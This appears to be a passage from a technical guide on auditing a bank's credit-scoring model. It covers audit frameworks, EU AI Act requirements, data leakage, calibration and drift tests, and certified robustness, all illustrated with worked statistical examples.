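None of these frameworks uses exactly the six categories in the left-hand column, and none has a heading called "explicability" or "methodological integrity". In 2018, Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed explicability as a principle of AI ethics that combines intelligibility and accountability. Most frameworks cover those two separately. They also tend to spread questions of methodological integrity across data, development and performance.

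*Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) uses only four categories: explainability, robustness, fairness and privacy. It combines these with seven levels of access, from reading about the development process to seeing everything in the model. At the fourth level, the auditor sees the model's outputs and the actual outcomes. In credit scoring, the paper's typical example of this level, the auditor can check whether the relationship between inputs and defaults has changed, but needs more access to stress-test the model fully.

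The same heading can also cover very different amounts of testing. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) covers a mock model that predicts loan defaults. It contains three technical tests, for explainability, robustness and fairness, and 85 process checks based on documents. Security has 14 process checks and no technical test, so a company could do well on security without anyone trying to attack its model.

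Fraunhofer adjusts the amount of work to the possible damage. The assessor first rates the need for protection under each dimension as low, medium or high, and analyses the risks in detail only if the rating is medium or high. Reliability can never be rated low, because that would mean even financial losses from a malfunction were negligible.

Auditors can use one test for several frameworks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) links the leakage of personal data to seven frameworks and laws, although it calls the match with the EU's AI Act narrow. In its worked example, testers gave a model personal information and measured how often that information appeared in the model's output. The model received an E for this risk and also for privacy as a whole, because the testers had assessed no other privacy risk. According to the paper, a representative privacy grade would need more tests.

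### Faults that fit two categories

Frameworks differ on how to categorize inputs crafted to mislead a model. For example, a loan broker might discover that changing "11 months in current job" to "12 months" often turns a refusal into an approval, and advise clients to round up. Koshiyama and colleagues define a robust system as one that is safe and not vulnerable to tampering, and AI Verify Foundation also counts resistance to attacks as robustness. Fraunhofer puts deliberately misleading inputs under reliability, alongside random noise. The EU's AI Act treats them as a cybersecurity issue.

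The choice matters because robustness tests estimate how often ordinary errors change a decision, while security tests check whether someone who is trying can find a change that works. Suppose each random variation of a rejected application has a 1 in 1,000 chance of approval. Honest mistakes would rarely produce an approval, but a broker who tries 1,000 independent variations has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one. It therefore makes sense to record the broker's trick as a security fault, even if robustness tests expose the same weakness. However, a high approval rate at one broker doesn't prove manipulation, and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* calls for test evidence behind any claimed cause of a weakness.

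A postcode that acts as a proxy for ethnicity can be a fault in the method, a source of bias or both. An audit checklist from the technology publisher TechTarget puts the search for such proxies under development and deployment, and fairness metrics under the effects on users. This division is sensible. The auditor would assess methodological integrity by asking why the developers included postcode and how much accuracy the model loses without it, and would assess bias by comparing outcomes between ethnic groups. Postcode might improve the predictions a lot and still cause a bank to refuse many more creditworthy people from one group, so the model could pass the first check and fail the second. If postcode adds nothing to accuracy and creates no difference in outcomes between groups, the fault is only in the method.

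Evidence of bias can also appear under explainability. The AI Verify sample report has a chart of the eight inputs that most affect the mock model's predictions, and they include gender and race. The comments on the chart concern whether to share these factors with stakeholders, not whether a lender should use them.

Privacy and security overlap in a similar way. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024) uses "information security" to mean how hard it is to extract training data from a model, which many auditors would call privacy. *Auditing AI systems in practice* describes a set of 86 cards for identifying threats to AI systems. The cards list inference attacks, which reveal facts about people in the data, under privacy, but list model inversion, which reconstructs such data from a model's outputs, under security. Koshiyama and colleagues put theft of the model under privacy. A simpler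 rule is to ask whose information leaks. It is a security fault if a competitor copies the loan model, because the bank loses a trade secret, but a privacy fault if an outsider learns that a neighbour was among the 120,000 borrowers.

### What falls between categories

An audit divided into categories can overlook basic accuracy. In the AI Verify sample report, the mock model was right for 50 percent of the original test cases and 26 percent of the altered ones. The report flags the 24-percentage-point drop as a possible lack of robustness. But 50 percent is no better than a coin toss for a yes-or-no prediction, so the model was useless even on the original cases. None of AI Verify's 11 principles is specifically about accuracy, although the title of one area mentions it.

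Some faults are outside the model. If the broker's clients lie about their jobs, the model may still estimate the risk correctly for the person described on the form, and the bank needs to check its applications better. Responsibility for such checks is also hard to audit. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found little research on how to evaluate accountability, compared with its importance in laws and standards.

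Conflicts between categories also don't fit within any single category. Koshiyama and colleagues note that researchers mostly study each category separately, although improving one can harm another. For example, a bank that deletes all data on ethnicity to protect customers' privacy makes it harder for an auditor to measure bias. In Fraunhofer's framework, the assessor weighs such trade-offs in a final assessment across all dimensions. The framework also covers changes over time in five of its six dimensions, because a model that was fair or secure at launch may not stay so.

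### What the EU AI Act requires of credit scoring

The leasing association Leaseurope explains that the EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. If the bank lent in the EU, its loan model would be classified as high-risk. The Act's requirements relate to all six audit categories, although it does not use those categories itself.

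Methodological integrity gets the most detail. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The loan model was trained only on applicants the bank had accepted, so the bank would have to show that such data are suitable for judging all applicants. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, must also keep technical documentation and manage risks throughout the system's life.

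Article 15 covers robustness and security. According to *Accuracy, Robustness, Cybersecurity*, a summary by the company Bauer Group, its requirements include declaring the system's accuracy in its instructions and making the system resilient to errors and faults. Providers must also protect the system against corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The high-risk requirements have no separate article on privacy, but Article 15 covers attacks on confidentiality, and the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, also applies.

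For explicability, the system must keep logs, and its instructions must help the bank interpret the scores. The bank must assign competent people to oversee the model and give them the authority to override it. This would be a significant change for a lender that decides every application by the score cutoff. Rejected applicants can ask for a clear explanation of the model's role and the main elements of the decision.

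Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against them. Banks that use credit-scoring systems must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, extends the legal basis for processing certain data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help an auditor who needs data on ethnicity to test whether postcodes act as a proxy for it.

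The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and robustness but sets no numerical thresholds, so banks and auditors have to choose and defend their own. It also does not require an external audit of credit-scoring systems, because providers may assess their own compliance.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a class of systems that, according to the law firm Paul Weiss, includes credit scoring. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, adds that the amendments clarify a grace period for systems already on the market. These systems come under the requirements only if their design changes significantly after the date of application. An auditor of an existing loan model would therefore need to know which version the bank was using on that date and what it has changed since.

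## Testing whether a model was soundly built

It makes sense to audit methodological integrity first because most other tests reuse the same data. A robustness test measures how far accuracy falls from a starting figure, and a bias test compares error rates between groups of borrowers in the test data. If those data are contaminated, the starting figure and the error rates are wrong. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes an audit catalogue from the certification company TÜV Austria under which performance results are valid only if the auditor has ruled out data leakage.

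### Data leakage

Data leakage gives a model information during development or testing that it will not have in use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines it as a spurious relationship between inputs and outcome that arises from collecting, sampling or preparing the data. The relationship disappears in real use, so test results usually overstate how well the model will perform.

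Researchers often measure the damage with the AUC (area under the ROC curve). For the loan model, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The simplest leak is a record that appears in both the training and the test data. Some of the bank's borrowers took out two loans between 2021 and 2023. If the developers split the loans at random, a borrower's first loan may end up in the training data and the second in the test data, and the model can do well by recognising the borrower. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* describes a brain-scan model that researchers tested in two ways on one dataset. Accuracy was 94 percent when images of the same patient could appear in both the training and the test data, and 66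 percent when they could not. The bank can avoid this problem by splitting its data by borrower instead of by loan.

A model may also use inputs that aren't known when the decision is made. The loan model uses each applicant's past repayment record. If the developers took that record from today's database, it may include missed payments on the very loan whose outcome the model is supposed to predict. In *PaMIR*, a collection of public credit datasets from the company zypl.ai, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) found 31 columns of information unavailable at application in the records of the lender Bondora. Only one of these columns had an AUC above 0.95 by itself, but the other 30 together predicted defaults perfectly. With only the information available at application, the AUC was 0.768.

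An auditor who only looks for suspiciously strong inputs would therefore miss most leaks of this kind. It's better to check when the bank first knew the value of each of the loan model's 25 inputs, including those that look harmless. In a set of US small-business loans, Liashkov and colleagues found a default rate of 3.6 percent when the recorded term was a multiple of 12 months and 87.7 percent when it was not, apparently because the recorded term of a failed loan showed when it had ended.

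Developers can also leak information while preparing the data. For example, they might replace each postcode with its default rate, a technique called target encoding, but calculate the rates before setting the test loans aside. In a postcode with two loans, a test borrower's own outcome then counts for half of the rate used to predict it. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) tested this with random categories unrelated to the outcome. The leak raised the AUC by 0.059 when each category had about two records, but by only 0.006 when each had about fifty.

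Other preparation errors matter much less. Scaling the inputs with averages from the whole dataset also lets the test data influence the model, but Sharma found that this had almost no effect on the AUC. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared types of leakage across 2,047 datasets and found the same. It found a far bigger effect when developers use test scores to choose between models, with picking the best of ten raising the AUC by 0.040 on average. Roth's averages come mostly from tables of independent records, so they are only a rough guide to lending data. If the loan model's developers made such an error, the auditor should repeat the test without it and report the difference.

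Finally, the test data may come from a different population than the one the model will serve, which Kapoor and Narayanan also count as leakage. One of their examples is a study of autism prediction that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. A lender's test data may not represent future applicants because the data are old or include only people it accepted.

### How common leakage is

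In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts don't measure how common leakage is, because the list includes only reviews that found errors.

More recent reviews report rates of leakage for single topics. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* examined 119 evaluations of models that diagnose schizophrenia from brain waves. At least 74 had leakage, 25 had none, and the rest were unclear. The median best accuracy was 97 percent with leakage and 86 percent without, although the studies may have differed in other ways. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* reviewed models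 for a dangerous tear in the main artery and found that 62.5 percent of the studies had selected inputs or filled in missing values before splitting the data.

*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* reports a more reassuring result, rating 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage, but its ratings are based on what the studies reported about their own methods. When Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on predicting civil wars, they found leakage that nobody could have detected by reading the papers. An auditor who reads only the bank's documentation could miss leakage for the same reason.

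### Testing on later loans

An out-of-sample test uses loans that played no part in building the model. The bank's developers might train the model on a random 70 percent of the loans from 2021 to 2023 and test it on the other 30 percent. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training data, but not whether it works on next year's applicants, because both sets of borrowers faced the same economic conditions.

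An out-of-time test uses loans from a later period. The auditor could test the finished loan model on loans made in 2024, whose one-year outcomes the bank has known since the end of 2025. Roth compared random and time-based tests on 14 datasets with real dates and found that random tests overstated the AUC by 0.023 on average. The gap was close to zero where the data did not change over time, so a larger gap suggests that the relationship between inputs and defaults is changing.

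Developers testing a model on past loans should train it only on loans whose outcomes were known at the simulated build date. To simulate a model built on 1 January 2023, they can use loans made up to the end of 2021 but must leave out those made in 2022, because a loan from December 2022 had no one-year outcome until December 2023. Liashkov and colleagues point out that two credit tests in a well-known general benchmark leave no such gap, so models in those tests learn from outcomes that a lender would not yet have known.

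Developers who want the most recent data may label young loans as good because they haven't defaulted yet. This makes the overall default rate look too low. *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026) found that it also badly distorted the estimated risk of borrowers with high credit scores relative to those with low scores, and that most of the distortion disappeared when training used final outcomes. The auditor of the loan model should check that every loan in the data is at least a year old before testing anything else.

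### The applicants the bank refused

The bank has no repayment data on the roughly 15,000 applicants it refuses each year, so even a perfectly run out-of-time test covers only people the bank approved using this model or an older one. At some lenders the gap is much larger. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications to the US lender LendingClub from 2012, of which only 53,367 became loans.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) could measure the resulting error because a lender had approved some applicants at random. Estimates of a model's AUC based only on normally accepted customers typically missed its AUC among all applicants by 0.12, which is about the difference between a mediocre credit model and a very good one. This lender had accepted only 20 to 40 percent of its applicants, and in simulations the problem shrank as the acceptance rate rose, so the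 loan bank's error is probably smaller.

Many lenders try to fill the gap by guessing how refused applicants would have behaved and adding the guesses to the data, a method called reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues found that their own version raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.817, while treating every refused applicant as a defaulter lowered it to 0.668. They had more success correcting the evaluation, where combining the known outcomes with estimated default probabilities for the refused applicants reduced the typical error in the AUC estimate from 0.12 to 0.01.

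*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) raises a more basic objection to reject inference. It reanalyses 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 of them and recorded 169 defaults. It concludes that the data cannot identify the quantity the correction is supposed to supply, because very different assumptions about the refused applicants would fit the bank's records equally well.

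Random approvals avoid the guesswork, but they cost money. Suppose the loan bank approves 500 refused applicants at random and 20 percent of them default. The 100 defaults cost $600,000 and the 400 repaid loans earn about $267,000, for a net loss of about $333,000. The bank learns that the default rate among refused applicants is between about 16.5 and 23.5 percent. Concentrating on people just above the cutoff, where it is least clear whom to refuse, would cost less and spare some people a debt they are unlikely to repay. If the bank has no such data, the auditor should limit any opinion on accuracy to the kind of applicants the bank accepts.

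### Ranking and calibration

A model can rank borrowers well and still get their default probabilities wrong. Halving every estimate from the loan model would leave the order of applicants and the AUC unchanged, but the bank would then accept people with a true default probability of up to 20 percent. Auditors therefore need separate tests of calibration, which is how closely the model's probabilities match actual default rates.

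The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which shows the shares of defaulters and good borrowers the bank would refuse at each possible cutoff. Suppose the auditor tests the model on 10,000 loans from 2024, of which 400 defaulted, and finds an AUC of 0.76. In 1988, Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published the standard way to calculate a confidence interval for the AUC.

For each defaulter, the auditor calculates the share of repaying borrowers whom the model rated as safer. For each repaying borrower, the auditor calculates the share of defaulters whom the model rated as riskier. Both sets of shares average 0.76. If their variance is 0.07 among the defaulters and 0.04 among the others, the standard error of the AUC is:

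√(0.07 ÷ 400 + 0.04 ÷ 9,600) = 0.013

The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.73 to 0.79. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 400 defaulters. If only 40 of the 10,000 loans had defaulted, the interval would be about three times as wide, so an auditor should ask how many defaults a test included, not just how many loans.

Developers often use cross-validation instead, dividing the data into perhaps five parts and testing on each in turn. Roth found that the usual 95 percent intervals from this method contained the correct value only 55 percent of the time. The training sets overlap, so the five results are less independent than the interval formula assumes.

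If the audit criterion is an AUC of at least 0.70, the loan model passes, because the whole interval is above that. Schweighofer and colleagues ask for this kind of positive proof, in which the evidence has to reject the null hypothesis that the model falls short. In their example, a model must be right more than 90 percent of the time. Getting 94 out of 100 cases right is not enough to show this (p = 0.117), but getting 188 out of 200 right is (p = 0.032).

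Calibration tests usually put the burden on the auditor to show that the model is wrong. In the one-sided binomial test, the null hypothesis is that the actual default rate is no higher than the predicted one. Suppose a model rates 1,000 loans at 2 percent, so the bank expects 20 defaults, but 30 occur. If defaults are independent, the probability of 30 or more can be calculated with the formula behind the Basel traffic light, using 1,000 loans instead of 250 trading days and 2 percent instead of 1 percent. The resulting p-value is 0.021, so at the usual 5 percent threshold the auditor would reject the 2 percent estimate as too low.

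The binomial test examines one group of loans at a time. *Validation of credit default probabilities via multiple testing procedures* (2010) contrasts it with the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which checks several groups together. The auditor sorts the loans into groups by predicted risk and adds up, over all groups:

(observed defaults − expected defaults)² ÷ [expected defaults × (1 − predicted rate)]

The 10,000 test loans might give these results, with 2,000 loans in each group:

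| Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | Observed defaults | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 32 | 7.3 |
| 2% | 40 | 50 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 60 | 62 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 100 | 92 | 0.7 |
| 9% | 180 | 164 | 1.6 |

The model predicted 400 defaults and 400 occurred, so it passes a test of the overall default rate. But its Hosmer-Lemeshow total is about 12.1, above the 11.1 threshold for significance at the 5 percent level for five groups of loans that the developers did not use to fit the model. The model exaggerates the differences between borrowers, predicting too few defaults in the safest group and too many in the riskiest. The bank may therefore be refusing some people whose true default probability is below 10 percent.

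*Validation of Default Probabilities* warns that how the auditor draws the groups can heavily affect the results of such tests, so the auditor should set the groups before seeing the outcomes.

### Defaults that move together

Both calibration tests assume that defaults are independent, but the same economic conditions affect many borrowers at once. Suppose the default rate is 1.5 percent in four years out of five, and a recession raises it to 4 percent in the fifth. The 2 percent estimate is then correct as a long-run average.

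With 1,000 loans, the chance of 30 or more defaults is about 96 percent in a recession and less than 0.1 percent in an ordinary year. Averaged over all years, the chance is about 19 percent, so the earlier p-value of 0.021 was far too small. The binomial test rejects the estimate at 29 or more defaults. If defaults were independent, it would reject a correct estimate in 3.3 percent of years. In this example, it rejects a correct estimate in 19.5 percent of years, including almost every recession.

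A small correlation is enough to cause this. If r is the correlation between the defaults of any two borrowers, the variance of the number of defaults among n loans is:

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here r is only about 0.005, but it raises the standard deviation from 4.4 defaults to 10.9. Testing more loans from the same year hardly helps, because a recession affects them all. The auditor needs data from more years, but the loan model's training data cover only three.

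*A traffic lights approach to PD validation* (Tasche, 2003) used the model behind the Basel II capital rules to derive tests of probability of default (PD) estimates that account for dependent defaults. A European Banking Authority staff paper, *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), proposed a correction to the binomial test that also accounts for correlation from one year to the next.

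Corrections of this kind make faults harder to find. In the recession example, the auditor could keep false alarms below 5 percent by rejecting the estimate only at 45 defaults or more. But suppose the true rates were 2.25 percent in ordinary years and 6 percent in recessions, for a long-run average of 3 percent instead of 2. The corrected test would detect the error only in recessions, which occur about one year in five. *Validation of Default Probabilities* quotes the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005) on this dilemma: sound rating systems do badly in tests that assume independence, while tests that allow for correlation detect only fairly obvious faults.

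The auditor also has to know whether the bank means its 2 percent default rate as a long-run average or as a forecast for that year. Forty defaults per 1,000 loans in a recession are no reason to reject a long-run average of 2 percent, but a 2 percent forecast for that year was wrong, whatever caused the extra defaults.

### Reproducing the model

The most direct way to check the developers' work is to repeat it. An auditor can rerun their code on their prepared data to see whether it produces the reported AUC, but if that data contains a leak, the rerun will have the same leak. Rebuilding the dataset from the bank's raw records takes longer, but it also tests how the developers prepared the data.

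Reproduction often reveals unexpected mistakes. The reanalysis of the German bank's applications found two errors in the original data preparation: age was coded incorrectly, and a duration variable had different categories for accepted and rejected applicants. Neither error changed the conclusions, but an auditor could not have known that in advance.

The auditor needs to confirm that both teams used the same data. Liashkov and colleagues compare each rebuilt dataset with a stored record of its rows, its defaults and a digital fingerprint of the original file, and their software stops if anything differs. Even when the data match, small differences in the result may be harmless, because some training methods involve chance. Roth found that rerunning random forests, which average many decision trees, with different random numbers typically changed the AUC by about 0.003. An auditor who gets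 0.757 where the bank reported 0.760 therefore has little reason for concern, but a result of 0.70 would need an explanation.

The model in the test report should be the same one that decides applications. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that validators typically check whether a model behaves the same way in production as it did in development. For the loan model, the auditor could rescore a few thousand recent applications and compare the results with the scores on file.

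### Comparison with a simpler model

A challenger is an alternative model that the auditor or validator builds for comparison. For the loan model, an obvious choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If the loan model's several hundred trees predict no better than this, their extra complexity brings the bank no benefit.

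Simple models perform about as well as complex ones more often than published results suggest. In research on predicting civil war, complex models seemed to predict far better than logistic regression, but the advantage practically vanished once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the data leakage. The case for complex models is stronger in credit scoring, where Kozodoi and colleagues cite evidence that boosted trees and similar methods outperform simpler ones.

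A challenger model trained on the same contaminated data will not reveal leakage. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared ten models of very different complexity. All reached an AUC of about 0.89, so the comparison alone would not have exposed the problem. Removing two inputs that patients would have only after a diagnosis lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05 and left all ten within 0.005 of each other.

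Suppose a logistic regression with clean data has an AUC of 0.75 on the 10,000 test loans, against 0.76 for the bank's model. Each AUC has a standard error of about 0.013, but the two models are tested on the same borrowers and tend to make the same mistakes, which DeLong's method takes into account. If the correlation between the two AUC estimates is 0.9, the standard error of their difference is √(2 × 0.013² × (1 − 0.9)), or about 0.006. The difference of 0.01 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.002 to 0.022, so the test does not show that the bank's model ranks borrowers better.

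The comparison is fair only if the auditor builds the challenger carefully, since a poor one makes any model look good. Even if a well-built challenger matches the bank's model on AUC, the bank's model might still be preferable because it is better calibrated near the 10 percent cutoff, where the decisions are made. If it isn't, the bank should explain why it prefers a model with several hundred trees to a formula that its staff could check by hand.

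## Testing robustness to changed inputs

A soundly built model can still fail when its inputs stop resembling the data it was trained on. No model withstands every change, so a claim of robustness can be tested only if it states which changes it covers, how large they can be, and how much loss of performance is acceptable. For example, an auditor can test the claim that the loan model's AUC falls by no more than 0.01 when up to 10 percent of applications arrive without a past repayment record. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* also requires the claim to identify the system or component it applies to. If the repayment records come from a credit bureau, an outage there could cause the system to make bad decisions even though the model works as designed.

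### Four kinds of change

Inputs can be noisy or missing, as when applicants misremember their income. The population can change, for example if the bank starts advertising to students. The link between inputs and outcome can also change. If rents rise sharply, an applicant is more likely to default than a 2022 borrower with the same income, debts and job. Finally, worst-case small changes are the smallest edits to a form that would reverse the decision, however unlikely. Attackers look for these edits, but they also show how much damage an honest mistake could do.

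The kind of change isn't always obvious. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit for marketing purposes, every applicant gains an enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody's risk has changed.

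Auditors can test how a model handles noisy or missing inputs by damaging the test data. Suppose the auditor deletes the repayment record from a random 10 percent of the 10,000 test loans from 2024, and the AUC falls from 0.760 to 0.752. The drop of 0.008 is within the claimed limit of 0.01, but the auditor should repeat the test with other random selections. But real gaps are rarely random. People who have never borrowed are more likely to lack a repayment record, so the auditor should also delete records from the borrowers with the shortest histories.

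The direction of the error matters too. A decision tree must send a blank value down one branch, and if the training data had few blanks, the choice of branch may be nearly arbitrary. If the average estimated default probability drops from 4 to 2.5 percent when the record is missing, the model is scoring applicants with an unknown history as if their history were good, and during an outage the bank would lend to people it should refuse.

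### Measuring a changed population

Drift tests compare a model's current inputs or scores with those from its development. Suppose when the developers built the loan model, 50 percent of the bank's borrowers were in the safest of three risk bands, 30 percent in the middle band and 20 percent in the riskiest. Today the shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Starting from the safest band, the cumulative shares are 50, 80 and 100 percent at development and 40, 70 and 100 percent today, so the largest gap is 0.10. That is about five times the usual threshold at the 5 percent level, which for two samples of 10,000 borrowers each is 1.36 × √(2 ÷ 10,000), or 0.019. The test needs groups with a natural order, so it suits income but not whether someone applied online or at a branch.

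Banks more often use the population stability index (PSI). For each group, the auditor calculates:

(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

The expected shares are those from development, and the PSI is the sum over all groups. The safest band contributes −0.10 × ln(0.8), or 0.022, the middle band contributes nothing, and the riskiest contributes 0.10 × ln(1.5), or 0.041, for a total of about 0.06. By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means the population is stable, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means the bank should investigate, and a higher value may mean it should rebuild the model.

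The same shift is highly significant in a statistical test. If nothing has changed and the samples are large, the PSI multiplied by a factor for sample size follows a chi-square distribution. With two samples of 10,000, the factor is 5,000 and the result is about 314, well above the 5 percent significance threshold of 6.0 for three groups. With two samples of 100, the result would be about 3.1, which is not significant.

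These results are compatible because the significance test shows that chance cannot explain the shift, while the rule of thumb classifies it as small. With 10,000 cases in each sample, even a PSI of 0.0012 would be significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give a similar example for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50 to 50.5 percent, and the p-value is 0.15 percent, but few bankers would rebuild a model over so small a change.

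The rule of thumb has a weak basis, though. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace it to a 1994 book by Lewis, who named the index and proposed the thresholds without a formal hypothesis. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, writes that people use the thresholds without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss faults. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with ten equal groups and no real change, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24 percent of samples of 50 cases. They also object that the PSI almost never reached 0.25 in samples of 500 when the true value was 0.1. This objection is less convincing, because the rule calls only for investigation when a shift is that size.

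Du Pisanie and colleagues propose a measure of effect size that does not depend on the number of cases, and they treat values above 0.1 as practically significant. The shift in the bank's risk bands scores 0.15, so it is practically significant by this convention, although it is "stable" by the earlier one.

A better approach is to decide beforehand how much change would matter. Potgieter and colleagues let the bank set the largest shift it will tolerate in any band, then test whether the actual shift exceeds it. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the loan bank's population would clearly fail, since two of its three bands moved by ten. Potgieter and colleagues also show how to express the tolerance in money, because limiting the shift in each band also limits the change in the average default probability.

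Auditors should run drift tests on the individual inputs as well as the final score, because opposite shifts in two inputs can leave the score unchanged. But testing all 25 inputs of the loan model at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false alarm 72 percent of the time if the inputs were independent, so auditors need a stricter threshold for each test.

### When the link changes

Drift tests on inputs do not check whether the predictions are still right. In the table, the average default rate rises from 4.0 to 4.7 percent for two different reasons.

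| Situation | Safest band | Middle band | Riskiest band | Average default rate | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At development | 50% of borrowers, 2% default | 30%, 4% default | 20%, 9% default | 4.0% | – |
| Changed population | 40%, 2% default | 30%, 4% default | 30%, 9% default | 4.7% | 0.06 |
| Changed link | 50%, 2.35% default | 30%, 4.7% default | 20%, 10.6% default | 4.7% | 0 |

If only the population changes, the model remains accurate, because borrowers in each band default as often as it predicts. But the bank still gets about 245 more defaults a year on its 35,000 loans, which cost it nearly $1.5 million, even though the PSI is in the range treated as stable. If the link between the inputs and default changes, the model understates the risk in every band, but the inputs look the same as before. A significance test on the inputs would therefore detect only the first change, even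 though only the second makes the model inaccurate.

The auditor can detect a changed link only by comparing predictions with outcomes within each band, which takes a year for the loan model. Drift tests are useful in the meantime because a large shift in the population is a reason to check the predictions early.

### Stress tests on slices

A model can perform well on average and still fail on one part of the data. In a slice test, the auditor measures the model's performance on a subset, such as self-employed borrowers or people in their first year at a job. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 test loans went to self-employed people. The model predicted that 30 of these loans (5 percent) would default, but 45 did. The 15 extra defaults add only 0.15 percentage points to the overall default rate, so they are easy to miss.

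The auditor can use this result to work out how much the mix of borrowers could change before the model's error became unacceptable. The model understates the default rate of the self-employed by 2.5 percentage points. If its predictions for everyone else are right, the overall understatement would exceed the agreed tolerance of half a point once the self-employed made up more than 20 percent of borrowers. They now make up 6 percent, so the bank has some margin, but a marketing campaign aimed at freelancers could quickly erase it.

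Testing many slices will turn up some bad results by chance. The p-value for the self-employed is about 0.005, which is below the 5 percent threshold for a single test. But if the auditor tested 20 slices, a simple correction divides that threshold by 20, to 0.0025, and the result is no longer significant. The auditor should choose the slices before seeing the outcomes and check any suspicious slice on new loans.

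Slices can represent only conditions that occur in the data. The training data for the loan model cover three years without a recession, so no slice shows how borrowers behave in one. Borrowers in towns where a large employer closed might be the nearest substitute. Otherwise the auditor has to assume how much default rates would rise, and the result is only as reliable as that assumption.

### Worst-case changes and guaranteed distances

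Most research on worst-case changes concerns images. Nguyen and Do (2025), in *RAISE*, note that robustness for tabular data, such as loan applications, has received much less attention. They tested three neural networks on German Credit, a small public dataset of loan applicants, and combined three measures of sensitivity to small changes into one score. The network with the best score, 0.91, lost five percentage points of accuracy under attack, while the other two lost four and one. An auditor should therefore look at the separate measures. None of the three measures covers missing data or a changed population.

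Randomized smoothing can prove that no harmful change exists within a limited distance of an input, which a failed search for such changes cannot do. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier from any existing one. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs the original classifier on all of them. The new classifier returns the class that the original chose most often.

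Suppose the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, where p is above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Then no change to the image smaller than this radius can alter the winner:

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it. The formula comes from the worst case, in which the original classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary at right angles to the change in the image. The change shifts all the noisy copies together, and the winning class loses votes fastest with this boundary. Even then, it keeps a majority until the change is as large as the radius.

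The true vote share is unknown, so the method uses a lower confidence bound. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 noisy copies to guess the winner, then count the votes of another 100,000. If 99,100 of these match the guess, the true share is at least 0.99 with 99.9 percent confidence. With noise of 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. If the vote is too close, the method gives no guarantee.

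The guaranteed radius grows slowly with the number of votes. With 1,000 unanimous votes it is 0.62, and with 100,000 it is 0.95. Smoothing also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was right 67 percent of the time, but only 49 percent of the time was it both right and guaranteed to a radius of at least 0.5. The guarantee covers only the new voting classifier, so a bank would have to use that classifier for its decisions.

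Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an image, a radius of 0.58 allows one pixel to change by about 148 of 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels to change by about 5 levels each. All pixels have the same units, and small changes to many of them are hard to see, so the radius has a fairly clear meaning.

A loan form mixes dollars, months and yes-or-no answers. To put the numbers on a common scale, the auditor could divide each by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is $30,000 for income and 60 months for time in the current job, a radius of 0.58 covers an error of about $17,000 in income or 35 months in the job. The two errors are the same size on this scale, but one may be far more likely than the other.

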